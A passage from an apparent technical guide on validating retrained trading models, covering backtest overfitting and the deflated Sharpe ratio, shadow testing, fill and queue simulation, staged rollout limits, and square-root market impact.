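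The third route is through delisted shares. Suppose that in one year 95 of 100 shares gain 8%, and the other five lose 80% and leave the exchange. The average return is 3.6%, but a database that lists only today's shares shows 8%. The error is worse for a model that buys shares after they have fallen, because the database includes only those that survived. Le Grice dropped companies with missing prices, which can remove shares that left the market partway through the sample. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.44 in its one test year, 2025. Even with clean data, an estimate from one year has a standard error of about 1, so the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 4.4.

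### Picking the best of many candidates

A firm can remove every leak and still fool itself by testing many candidates and keeping the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best of N worthless candidates should look. If they are independent and the firm tests each on y years of data, the expected maximum annual Sharpe ratio is approximately:

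E[max] ≈ (1 ÷ √y) × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

Take 52 candidates, one for each week of the year, none with any skill and each tested on one year. Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/52) is 2.07 and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/141.4) is 2.45, so:

E[max] ≈ 0.423 × 2.07 + 0.577 × 2.45 ≈ 2.3

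The Sharpe ratio of 2.3 here is pure luck, though most investors would be delighted with it. Ten candidates are enough to produce 1.57. With five years of data, a firm that tries about 45 independent candidates should expect the best one to reach a ratio of 1 even if all of them are worthless. A separate test period does not help if the firm keeps going back to it, because each look is another trial.

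Successive retrained versions of one model are far from independent, because they share most of their training data and make many of the same trades. If every pair of the 52 versions had returns with a correlation of 0.9, the expected maximum would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), falling from 2.3 to about 0.7. A lucky test year still raises every version's result, including the live model's, so a firm learns more from the gap between the candidate's backtest and the live model's than from the candidate's result alone. The version with the highest measured ratio also may not have the highest true ratio, as *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out.

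Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. It replaces the usual hurdle of zero with the ratio that the best of N worthless trials would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²)]

SR is the chosen candidate's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns), T is the number of returns, and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. Skewness measures whether large losses or large gains are more common, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

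Suppose the best of the 52 independent candidates has normally distributed returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 252 days, or 0.157 a day. Against a hurdle of zero, the formula gives 0.99, which looks conclusive. With 52 trials, the hurdle is 0.145 a day and the deflated figure is only 0.58.

The 0.58 means that a candidate whose true ratio was exactly at the hurdle would produce a result of 2.5 or lower about 58% of the time. It is not the chance that the candidate has skill, which also depends on how many of the firm's ideas are good. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) makes this mistake when it interprets its own deflated ratio as a 40% chance that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors, along with neglecting the power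 of a test, meaning its chance of detecting real skill.

Low statistical power is a serious weakness of this test. To reach a deflated figure of 0.95 in the example, the best candidate would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4. A strategy with a true ratio of 2, which would be excellent, has only about a one in 40 chance of measuring that high in one year. A strict threshold therefore rejects nearly all good candidates along with the worthless ones.

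The hurdle can rise quickly. With 545 trials and 139 test days, the hurdle in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) was 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, far above anything its strategies achieved. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated figure of 0.42, so luck could easily explain its performance.

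All of this depends on an accurate value of N, and people forget their failed experiments. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) therefore has the software log every distinct strategy evaluation as it happens. Correlated trials complicate the count, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the effective number of independent trials instead of the raw total, and the South African study groups similar strategies into clusters and counts the clusters. A firm that adjusts N this way risks correcting for correlation twice, because similar versions have similar Sharpe ratios, which already lowers V and hence the hurdle.

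### How backtests compare with later results

Among these studies, the largest drop from backtest to live performance comes from products that investment banks sold to clients. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez, examines 215 rule-based strategies from 15 banks that ran live between 2005 and 2015. They were selected for having enough data from a database of about 3,000, according to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 afterwards. The median strategy lost 73% of its backtested ratio.

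That is far more than the 26% that McLean and Pontiff treated as the upper limit for luck in academic predictors. Heavier selection is a likely cause, because banks had a commercial reason to launch whatever looked best on past data. But the 73% also includes any real decline from competition or changing markets, which the study cannot fully separate from the effect of selection.

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), by Thomas Wiecki and three colleagues, compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms over 2010 to 2015 with their results from June 2015 to February 2016. The algorithms came from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading strategies. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, a backtest measure typically explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in the same measure afterwards, and the correlation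 for annual returns was negative.

This result is weaker evidence against the backtests than it seems, because eight months is a very short test. Over that period, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.2 from chance alone. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, even backtests free of selection would have explained only about 2% of the variation in later results, or about 8% if the standard deviation were 0.5. The finding could therefore mean that the backtests were badly overfitted, or that the algorithms differed little in skill.

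Newer evidence is more limited. Guecioueur (2023) studied investors who used machine learning on a trading platform and found that they could benefit substantially from it, but their later Sharpe ratios varied widely, even among strategies that used the same information. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 study by Carlin and colleagues that followed AI-managed household portfolios forward in time and found no statistically significant abnormal returns.

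These studies all concern whole strategies, most of them new. A routine retraining starts from a model that already has a live record, and the firm usually picks from a handful of similar versions, so it would be wrong to discount the candidate's whole Sharpe ratio by 73%. The claimed improvement over the live model deserves more suspicion. If a firm uses one year of data to pick the best of 52 versions that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, it should expect the winner's Sharpe ratio to look about 0.7 higher than the average version's, even if all are equally good.

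## Shadow testing: running a candidate on live data without sending orders

Unlike a backtest, a shadow test uses data that did not exist when the firm chose the candidate, so the choice can't inflate the result. It also puts no money at risk, because the firm records the candidate's orders without sending them. It is good at finding software faults and fairly good at comparing forecasts, but it is a poor guide to profit, because nobody knows what would have happened to the orders if they had been sent.

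### Setting up the test

The candidate and the live model should receive the same market data at the same time. The firm's software can decode each incoming message and then pass a copy to each model. The candidate should run on separate hardware, or at least as a separate process, so that it can't slow the live model down. It also needs its own state, which is everything a model carries from one moment to the next, such as the recent prices used to compute its features, the averages used to scale them and any weights it adjusts as it runs. If the two models share any of this state, the candidate can alter live trading without sending an order.

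The current position is part of the state too, and no way of handling it is perfect. Suppose the live model holds 2,000 shares and the candidate's target is 4,000. If the candidate always starts from the live model's position, it orders 2,000 shares. This tests each decision separately but doesn't show how the candidate's decisions would add up over a day. If the firm instead keeps an imaginary position for the candidate, it has to assume which of the candidate's orders filled, and one wrong assumption affects every later order. The firm can record both versions with little extra effort.

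The candidate should have no route to the exchange, which means its machine should have no exchange login and no network connection to the system that sends orders. A setting that makes the candidate discard its orders is weak protection, since one wrong configuration file could reverse it. The firm should still run the intended orders through a copy of the pre-trade limits to learn how many the limits would have blocked.

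For each decision, the firm records the inputs, the forecast, the intended order and the model version, along with when the data arrived, when the forecast was ready and when the order would have left. These timestamps must come from the same clock as the live model's. If the candidate's clock is 50 milliseconds behind, its forecasts will appear to come before price moves that had already begun.

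### Faults that appear quickly

Many firms compute features with one program for training, which reads stored history, and another for live trading, which processes messages one at a time. The two can differ in small ways. One may measure a ten-second price trend by the exchange's timestamps and the other by arrival times, or one may count volume in shares and the other in lots of 100. The model then gets inputs unlike those it was trained on, but its forecasts may still look ordinary. To find such errors, the firm can store the features that the candidate received, recompute them overnight with the training program and check for mismatches.

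The same check exposes features that use future information. If the training program divided each trade's size by the day's total volume, the live program can't produce that feature at 10 am, because the total isn't known until the close.

Missing data cause similar trouble, because stored histories are usually cleaner than live feeds. If a feed drops out for a few seconds and the software fills the gap with zeros, the model gets the same input as from a perfectly balanced order book. The live system needs the same rule for gaps that the firm used in training. Dutta, for example, carried the last value forward over one missing 30-second snapshot but excluded any stretch of data with a longer gap.

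A shadow test also measures how long the candidate takes to respond, which many backtests ignore. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, ran 14 trading methods on an exchange's paper-trading system, which accepts orders but executes them with simulated money. The delay between decision and execution averaged 19 seconds for conventional machine-learning methods and almost nine minutes for two agents built on language models. For a market maker, the candidate's slowest responses matter as well as the average, since they are likely to come when the market is busiest.

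Finally, the candidate's intended positions may be too large or too concentrated in a few shares, or they may reverse too often. In the earlier ten-share example, a shadow test would have revealed the six flipped decisions on the first morning. None of these checks requires waiting for labels, so a few days may be enough if they include busy periods such as the market open, the close and an options expiry.

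### Comparing forecasts in pairs

Judging whether the candidate forecasts better takes longer. Because both models make forecasts at the same moments, the firm can compare their losses, meaning their forecast errors on some scale, one pair at a time:

d = live model's loss − candidate's loss

t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √number of pairs)

The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way of comparing two forecasters, pairs their errors day by day. This works well because some days are hard for every model, and pairing cancels most of that shared difficulty.

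Suppose each model's daily loss has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two models' losses have a correlation of 0.99. The standard deviation of the daily difference is then 0.02 × √(2 × (1 − 0.99)), or about 0.0028. If the candidate's true advantage is 0.001, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 32 days. If the firm instead compared the candidate's losses with the live model's from an earlier period, it would need about 3,200 days of losses from each model.

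Each pair should cover a day or a week rather than a single forecast. Five-minute forecasts made 30 seconds apart share most of their outcome, so counting them separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Shadow Before Swap

Dutta tested a rule of this kind, called Shadow Before Swap, on the 48 weeks of crypto futures data mentioned earlier. Every 30 seconds, each model estimated the chances that the price five minutes later would be more than 5 basis points higher, more than 5 basis points lower, or in between. Eight cryptocurrencies, two types of contract for each and three random starting points gave 48 parallel histories, each with 11 retraining dates, for a total of 528 candidates.

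The live models also kept learning between those dates. As each outcome arrived, each model slightly adjusted the weights in its last layer. It also updated the averages used to scale its inputs.

On each retraining date, the procedure copied the whole live model, including these averages and the queue of forecasts whose outcomes were not yet known, and retrained the copy on the previous four weeks of data. The live model and this candidate then ran side by side for a week. Each had its own queue and learned from outcomes as they arrived, but the system used only the live model's forecasts.

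The loss on each forecast was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what actually happened. If the price rose and the live model had given that a 34% chance, its loss was 1.079. A candidate that had said 35% had a loss of 1.050. The promotion rule was:

advantage = average of (live model's loss − candidate's loss) over the trial week

promote the candidate if advantage ≥ 0.0001

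An advantage of 0.0001 means that the candidate typically gave the true outcome a probability about one part in 10,000 higher, so even a very small win meets the threshold. A promoted candidate kept what it had learned during the trial and became the starting point for later candidates. The procedure discarded the candidates that were not promoted.

Dutta replayed the same data under three other policies. The last two columns show how much lower the average loss was with Shadow Before Swap.

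| Comparison policy | What it does | Reduction in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar replacement | Installs every retrained model at once | 0.1472% | 0.1139% to 0.1754% |
| Blind promotion | Waits for the same one-week trial, then installs every candidate | 0.0755% | 0.0521% to 0.0980% |
| Maintenance | Never fully retrains, but keeps making the small adjustments | 0.0428% | 0.0301% to 0.0554% |

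Shadow Before Swap promoted 114 of the 528 candidates, or 22%. The comparison with blind promotion is the cleanest test of the rule, because both policies train candidates and wait a week, and they differ only in whether they use the result. The table also implies that calendar replacement and blind promotion, which retrain on schedule and install every result, did worse than maintenance, which never fully retrains.

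In the later 26 weeks, a one-week trial correctly predicted whether a candidate would have an advantage over the next three weeks only 74% of the time. The rule still worked because it kept out the worst candidates. Setting the threshold anywhere from zero to 0.0005, or extending the trial to two or three weeks, barely changed the gains.

These gains are very small. Assigning equal probability to all three outcomes gives an average loss of 1.099, and the models here averaged about 1.065. The improvement over maintenance was 0.000455, which raises the typical probability on the true outcome from about 34.50% to 34.52%. Dutta measured forecasts, not profits, and trading costs might outweigh any profit from an improvement of that size.

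The stronger argument for the rule comes from a case where retraining went badly wrong. Dutta replaced the network with a temporal convolutional network, for which the same retraining recipe worked poorly. The candidates did well on validation data from just before each retraining date, then failed on the week that followed. Calendar replacement ended with an average loss of 12.65 and blind promotion with 15.87. A loss of 12.65 means that the models typically assigned a probability of about three in a million to what happened, far worse than guessing. Shadow Before Swap rejected 236 of the 240 candidates and had a loss of 1.0714, almost the same as maintenance at 1.0712. The rule therefore looks more valuable as a low-overhead safeguard against a broken retraining process than as a way to improve a sound one.

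Freezing the live model during the trial would simplify the comparison but favour the candidate. Suppose that over the week a frozen copy of the live model would have an average loss of 1.0660, the adapting live model has 1.0650, and the candidate has 1.0655. The candidate beats the frozen copy by 0.0005, five times the threshold, but it is worse than the model that is actually trading. The candidate has to keep adapting too, since it would do so if promoted. This problem doesn't arise for a model whose weights stay fixed between retrainings.

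Dutta's study replayed past data, nearly all of it from one exchange, so it could not reveal the live software faults described above. Its labels also arrived unusually quickly. At one forecast every 30 seconds, a week supplies about 20,000 outcomes per contract, although they overlap. An investment model that predicts returns over 20 trading days would have no complete outcomes after a week.

A firm can't avoid that wait by studying the candidate's own estimates of its uncertainty. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that when concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, no summary of such estimates can detect it better than chance. In the paper's historical simulations, scoring each forecast on the part of the return that had already occurred did help. This gives an earlier signal, but it tests the forecast against a slightly different target from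 the one the model was trained on.

### What would have happened to the orders

To estimate profit from the candidate's forecasts, the firm has to decide which of the candidate's orders would have filled and at what price. This is easiest for small orders that trade immediately at the best available price, since the order book shows that price. Even then, the estimate can be too favourable. Yu and colleagues ran four of their methods in a backtest, in paper trading and with real money over the same four weeks in August and September 2026, using only orders that trade immediately. The average gap between intended and executed prices was about 3 basis points in paper trading and 19 with real money, although the delay grew only from 39 to 47 seconds.

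Paper trading still came closer to the real results than the backtest did on all five performance measures. It halved the average error in the Sharpe ratio, from 1.91 to 0.94, but reduced the error in total return only from 3.2 to 2.9 percentage points. One method gained 10.1% in paper trading and 3.7% with real money. A test of four methods over four weeks is too small to establish how large the gap usually is.

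Resting orders, which wait at a chosen price for someone to trade against them, are much harder to judge. On most exchanges, orders at the same price are filled first come, first served, so an order's result depends on its place in the queue. *Same Book, Different Fills* (Danait, Zamora and Boier, 2026) gives the example of a trader who joins a queue behind 300 shares. Other orders join later, and then someone cancels 100 shares. If those shares were ahead of the trader, 200 remain ahead; otherwise there are still 300. Many data feeds report only the total at each price, which falls by 100 in both cases.

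The orders that do fill are also worse than average, which traders call adverse selection. In *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) measured this with real orders in Binance's main bitcoin futures contract. For a week in February 2024, they kept a minimum-sized buy order at the best bid and a sell order at the best offer, without using a forecast. They cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 127,051 filled, or about 55%.

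If sellers push the price down through a buy order, the order always fills, and its owner immediately loses money. If the price rises first, the order often doesn't fill, and its owner misses the gain. In the experiment, the average return within seconds was about −0.8 basis points, or −0.3 after the exchange's rebate. When the queue was long on the order's side and short on the opposite side, orders filled from the first tenth of the queue lost 0.06 basis points over the next second, while those filled from the last quarter lost 0.78.

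Albers and colleagues then selected the orders that a textbook market-making strategy would have used. The strategy quotes on both sides and, after one order fills, waits for the other to close the position. It lost almost 60% in a little over three days, even with the rebates. They point out that much of the academic literature misses this because it assumes that orders fill at random or are always first in the queue.

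### A candidate that is profitable only on paper

Suppose a market-making candidate is in a shadow test on a share with a best bid of $99.99 and a best offer of $100.01. It makes 1,000 separate quotes a day, each to buy 100 shares at the bid. The firm values every purchase at the midpoint a few seconds later. The candidate has some skill, so the price rises after its quotes more often than it falls. The last column shows how often the order would really have filled from the back of the queue.

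| Next move of the midpoint | Share of quotes | Profit per share if filled | Chance of a fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 2 cents | 40% | 3 cents | 10% |
| None | 25% | 1 cent | 50% |
| Down 2 cents | 35% | −1 cent | 100% |

If every quote fills, the average profit per share is:

0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.35 × 1 = 1.10 cents

On 100,000 shares a day, that is $1,100. With the realistic chances, the profit per share quoted is:

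0.40 × 0.10 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.50 × 1 − 0.35 × 1.00 × 1 = −0.105 cents

The candidate therefore loses $105 a day. Most of its apparent profit came from purchases just before the price rose, and nine in ten of those would never have happened.

Correcting the number of fills is not enough to fix the estimate. About 51.5% of the quotes fill in the realistic case, but if the firm assumes a random 51.5% fill, it still expects a profit.

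| Assumption | Quotes that fill | Daily result |
|---|---|---|
| Every quote fills | 100% | $1,100 profit |
| A random selection fills | 51.5% | $567 profit |
| Front of the queue | 67% | $210 profit |
| Back of the queue | 51.5% | $105 loss |
| Only if the price falls through the quote | 35% | $350 loss |

The front-of-queue figure assumes 30% of quotes fill before a rise and 80% when the price stays still. The last rule counts only the fills the firm can be sure of, which are the bad ones.

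Assuming that every quote fills also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second candidate forecasts better, and the price rises after 50% of its quotes and falls after 25%. Under that assumption, it appears to earn $400 a day more than the first candidate. If its orders wait at the back of the queue, the true improvement is only $130 a day, because the extra good quotes seldom fill.

### Fill models and market simulators

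Simple assumptions about fills and costs can change which model ranks first. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested 12 trading strategies on synthetic prices under six sets of these assumptions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between the rankings under near-ideal fills and under harsher conditions was 0.82 in calm markets but only 0.21 in volatile ones. The margins of error for these two figures overlap. The strategies also traded only two assets, and in a related comparison, agreement rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten.

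Queue models are better. They estimate how many shares are ahead of an imaginary order and reduce that number as other orders trade or are cancelled. Most feeds don't show which orders were cancelled, so the model has to assume where in the queue they were. Danait and colleagues replayed 2025 data for two Tokyo shares under rules that took cancellations from the front of the queue, from the back or at random. In the thinly traded share, resting orders completed 18% of their intended volume within five minutes under the front rule and 10% under the back rule. In the more active share, the figures were 97% and 90%. The choice of rule changed the estimated trading cost by 1.0 basis points in the thinly traded share and 0.4 in the more active one.

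Those differences are large for a market maker that hopes to earn a fraction of a basis point per trade, but they don't always change the decision. Under all three rules, resting orders cost less on average than trading immediately. Danait and colleagues recommend reporting the results under every rule instead of a single estimate. A firm could then require a candidate to beat the live model under every rule. The candidate in the worked example fails this test because it makes money at the front of the queue and loses it at the back.

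Some exchanges publish every order, which removes most of the guesswork about cancellations. With this data, a firm can insert an imaginary order into the recorded queue and follow it until enough shares ahead of it have traded or been cancelled. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) replayed a year of American stock-index futures this way, though it uses "shadow" to mean a real order that copies the price of someone else's. The copying became less useful as the delay before each copy grew, so a replay that assumes orders arrive sooner than they really would gives wrong answers even with an exact record of the queue.

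A replay also leaves out how other traders would react to the candidate's orders. If the candidate had really offered to buy 10,000 shares, others might have raised their bids or cancelled their offers to sell, but the recorded data stays the same. This matters little for a minimum-sized order but a great deal for a large one.

Reactive simulators are meant to fill that gap. In a queue-reactive model, the chances that the next event is a new order, a cancellation or a trade depend on the current order book. Such a model can estimate fills for many kinds of order. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), for example, a smaller share of an order was filled when its price was further from the market, and a larger share when it was allowed to wait longer. Order size had only a small effect.

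Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, found that the standard version of these models spreads events too evenly over time and therefore overestimates fills. In real data for four American shares, the most common gap between events was about 29 microseconds, roughly the time a fast trader needs to receive an update and respond. About a quarter of events came even sooner, in many cases probably because several traders were racing to act on the same signal. When the next event comes that quickly, their simulator can treat the strategy's order as having lost the race.

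Noble and colleagues also made simulated prices partly recover after a burst of buying or selling. In one test, a strategy's profit kept rising with its position limit when they ignored its market impact, but levelled off or fell when they included it. They chose the strength of this effect to match a theoretical curve, so how much profit is lost depends on that choice.

A simulator can also match a market statistic for the wrong reason. Real order-book data look different when played backwards, and *Neural Estimation of Irreversibility in Real and Simulated Limit Order Book Paths* (2026) reports that a queue-reactive simulator reproduced the size of this difference. In real markets the difference comes partly from the sequence of events, but in the simulator it came from the mix of events and not their sequence. A candidate that relies on sequences of events could therefore perform quite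 differently in the simulator than in a real market.

Newer simulators use neural networks that generate order-book messages one at a time, as a language model generates text. In *LOB-Bench* (2025), one such network reproduced most of the price response to single events. The response to a long series of orders is harder to reproduce. In real markets, each further order tends to move the price less than the one before, and the price partly recovers after the series ends. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserted series of 100 small orders into five neural simulators for each of five Nasdaq shares. In all 25 combinations, the simulated price rose too steeply as the series went on, and none showed a convincing recovery.

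For AMD shares, the overall response was 4 to 17 times as strong as in real markets. For the one share not in the training data, it was at least 24 times as strong. As a check, Nigmatulin and colleagues also put the orders into a plain replay, which showed no response. A replay would therefore make a candidate's large orders look almost free, while these simulators would make them look far too expensive. The simulators that produced the most realistic data did not reliably give the most realistic response to orders, so a firm can't choose one by how much its output resembles a real market.

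The live model's trading record is a good check on any fill model. The firm can feed the live model's past quotes into the fill model and compare the predicted fills with the real ones, including how prices moved after each fill. Noble and colleagues suggest using a firm's records of missed orders in a similar way, to estimate how often it loses races. If the fill model predicts a profit on quotes that lost money, the firm shouldn't trust its predictions for the candidate.

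The live model's trading also distorts the test. If both models quote at $99.99, the candidate's imaginary order may wait behind the live model's real one, which would not be there after a switch. If both models buy, the live model's market impact may give the candidate a paper profit it could not have made alone. The more the candidate differs from the live model in the price and timing of its quotes, the less the firm can learn from past fills about how the candidate's quotes would perform.

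## Gradual rollout: raising the money at risk in steps

A shadow test can't show for certain how a candidate model's orders would fill or what they would cost. The firm knows little about either when it starts a gradual rollout, so it needs to limit how much it can lose from a mistake.

### What the firm limits

Article 8 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which traders call RTS 6, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of venues that receive its orders. The article, which also applies in Britain, gives no figures and does not require the limits to rise in steps. It does not cover trading hours or losses, which a firm can usefully limit too.

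These limits guard against different errors. A cap on positions limits what a price move can cost. Caps on the value and number of orders limit how much a program stuck in a loop can trade before anyone reacts. With few instruments and venues, staff can check every fill by hand. Restricted hours keep the candidate away from the open and the close, when prices often move fastest, although the firm will eventually have to test it at those times too.

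The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and sent small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when moving it to a new market. Some documented every stage, but others had no formal deployment procedure. The review is evidence that phased release is common, but it gives no step sizes, durations or loss figures, so it doesn't show whether phased release prevents losses.

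### Limits that block orders

A rollout depends on pre-trade limits that keep working when the candidate model fails. ESMA's February 2026 briefing lists five types of limit that firms should normally apply to every instrument they trade by algorithm.

| Control | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Price collar | An order at a price too far from the market |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money |
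| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares or contracts |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations |
| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating its trades |

ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks too. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may go ahead anyway. A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't lift it alone or with a colleague's consent. Changing a hard block requires a thorough review that involves risk management and compliance. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader can override it, even if the firm calls it hard. This matters in a rollout because the person watching the candidate may also have built it, and may see a blocked order as a missed profit. If the size limits are hard blocks, nobody on the trading desk can move the candidate to the next step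 alone.

A limit on single orders is also not enough. Suppose the candidate is set to buy $50,000 of a share in pieces of up to $10,000. If a fault stops it from counting its earlier fills, it may keep buying past $50,000, and every piece will pass the $10,000 check. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total.

The checks should run outside the candidate's own program. Many firms in the FCA's review ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. ESMA also expects firms to test the limits before use and count how often each one triggers. During a rollout, frequent triggers may mean the candidate is faulty, or the limits are too tight to test the strategy as designed.

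### A four-step schedule

Suppose a firm wants a candidate model to manage $100 million of positions in 500 stocks and expects daily results to have a standard deviation of 0.4% of the positions' value. The firm might use the following limits.

| Limit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total positions | $1m | $5m | $25m | $100m |
| Shares | 20 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Venues | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
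| Largest order | $10,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 |
| Orders a day | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours | 11 am to 2 pm | 10 am to 3 pm | All but the auctions | All |
| Trading days | 5 | 10 | 20 | First 20 |
| Loss budget | $18,000 | $126,000 | $894,000 | $3.6m |

If a fault makes the candidate send as many orders as its limits allow and lose 10 basis points on each, it would lose $2,000 a day in step 1 and $400,000 a day in step 4.

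The loss budget is the loss at which the firm stops the step. Here it is twice the standard deviation of the result over the whole step:

loss budget = 2 × 0.4% × positions × √days

For step 3, that is 2 × $100,000 × √20, or $894,000. A smaller multiple would stop more good candidates after ordinary bad luck. Even with a multiple of 2, a candidate whose true average profit is zero has a 4.6% chance of using up the budget in any one step and a 17% chance of doing so in at least one of the four. A sudden price move can also push the loss past the budget before the firm closes the positions.

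The budgets are poor at catching a candidate that is merely bad. One with a true annual Sharpe ratio of −2, which loses an average of about $50,000 a day at full size, still has a 73% chance of getting through the first three steps. A budget for losses relative to the live model would catch it sooner. If the two models' profits have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has only about a third of the standard deviation of either one, so the step 3 budget could be $283,000 for the same chance of a false alarm. The firm still needs the absolute budget, since both models can lose money together.

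Because profits reveal so little in a few weeks, the conditions for moving up should rest mainly on things that the firm can measure quickly:

- Every order, fill and position matches the firm's records, and somebody has explained each blocked order.
- The live forecasts match those of a second copy of the candidate running on the same data.
- Slippage and the share of orders filled are close to what the firm predicted before the step began.
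- The step has included busy markets as well as quiet ones, and the loss is within budget.
- The expected profit is still positive after the costs predicted for the next size.

Slippage on small orders is fairly easy to measure. If its standard deviation across orders is 5 basis points, the average over 400 independent fills has a standard error of 0.25 basis points. Step 1 allows that many orders in two days.

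The limits in the early steps can change how the strategy performs. With 20 stocks instead of 500, the candidate may be unable to offset its risks, so its results may vary by more than 0.4% a day. If it has to close its positions by 2 pm, it also pays trading costs that the full version would avoid. The firm should rerun its backtest under each step's limits and compare the live results with that backtest.

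### Why costs grow with size

A candidate can pass every early test and still lose money at full size, because larger orders move the price more. The usual estimate is the square-root impact law:

cost = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

The firm estimates Y from data, and it is usually around 1. "Order size" means the whole order, even if the firm trades it in many pieces. Suppose Y is 1, daily volatility is 2%, the share trades $100 million a day, and the candidate's forecasts are worth 10 basis points before impact.

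| Order | Part of daily volume | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 2 basis points | $8 profit |
| $111,000 | 0.11% | 6.7 basis points | $37 profit |
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 10 basis points | Zero |
| $1 million | 1% | 20 basis points | $1,000 loss |

The pilot order keeps four-fifths of its edge after trading costs, but an order 100 times as large costs ten times as much per dollar traded and loses money. Total profit is highest at an order size of about $111,000, well below the break-even size.

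The formula gives the price move by the end of the order, but the firm buys the earlier pieces at lower prices. If the price follows the same square-root path during the order and the firm buys at a steady pace, the average cost is two-thirds of that final move. The $1 million order then costs 13 basis points, which is still more than the forecast is worth, even before the cost of selling.

The best evidence for the square-root law of price impact comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock in one of two periods, the average exponent was 0.489, where 0.5 is an exact square root. The exponents varied between stocks about as much as they would by chance if the true exponent were always 0.5.

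Trading more slowly may not reduce price impact much. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) write in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact even if one is executed ten times as fast as the other. They say the square-root law typically holds for orders of up to about 10% of daily volume. Its cause is still disputed, and one theory derives it from the fact that past prices barely help to predict future ones. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that this would require market participants to work out which anonymous trades belong together, and they favour an explanation based on the volumes that buyers and sellers must match.

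For a firm planning a rollout, the value of Y matters more than its explanation. Sato and Kanazawa found that Y averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.5 across traders. Vasaikar's *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimated 0.69 for Apple shares, using public data that don't identify traders. The estimate halved to 0.34 after a correction for other people's trades that the method had probably counted as part of the same order. The $1 million order costs 7 basis points and makes money if Y is 0.34, but it costs 30 basis points if Y is 1.5.

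The exponent isn't fully settled either. *Empirical Study of Market Impact Conditional on Order-Flow Imbalance* (2020) cites earlier research that found about 0.6. If a pilot order of 0.01% of daily volume costs 2 basis points, an order 100 times as large should cost 20 basis points with an exponent of 0.5, but about 32 with 0.6.

The square-root law also fits worst for orders as small as a pilot's. In American institutional orders, *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (2018) found that the cost of very small orders grows in proportion to their size, and only larger orders follow the square root. *Co-impact* (2018) found that for orders below about 0.01% of daily volume, the measured impact levels off above zero because other investors are trading the same way at the same time. The impact measured in a pilot may therefore come more from other investors' trades than from the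 firm's own.

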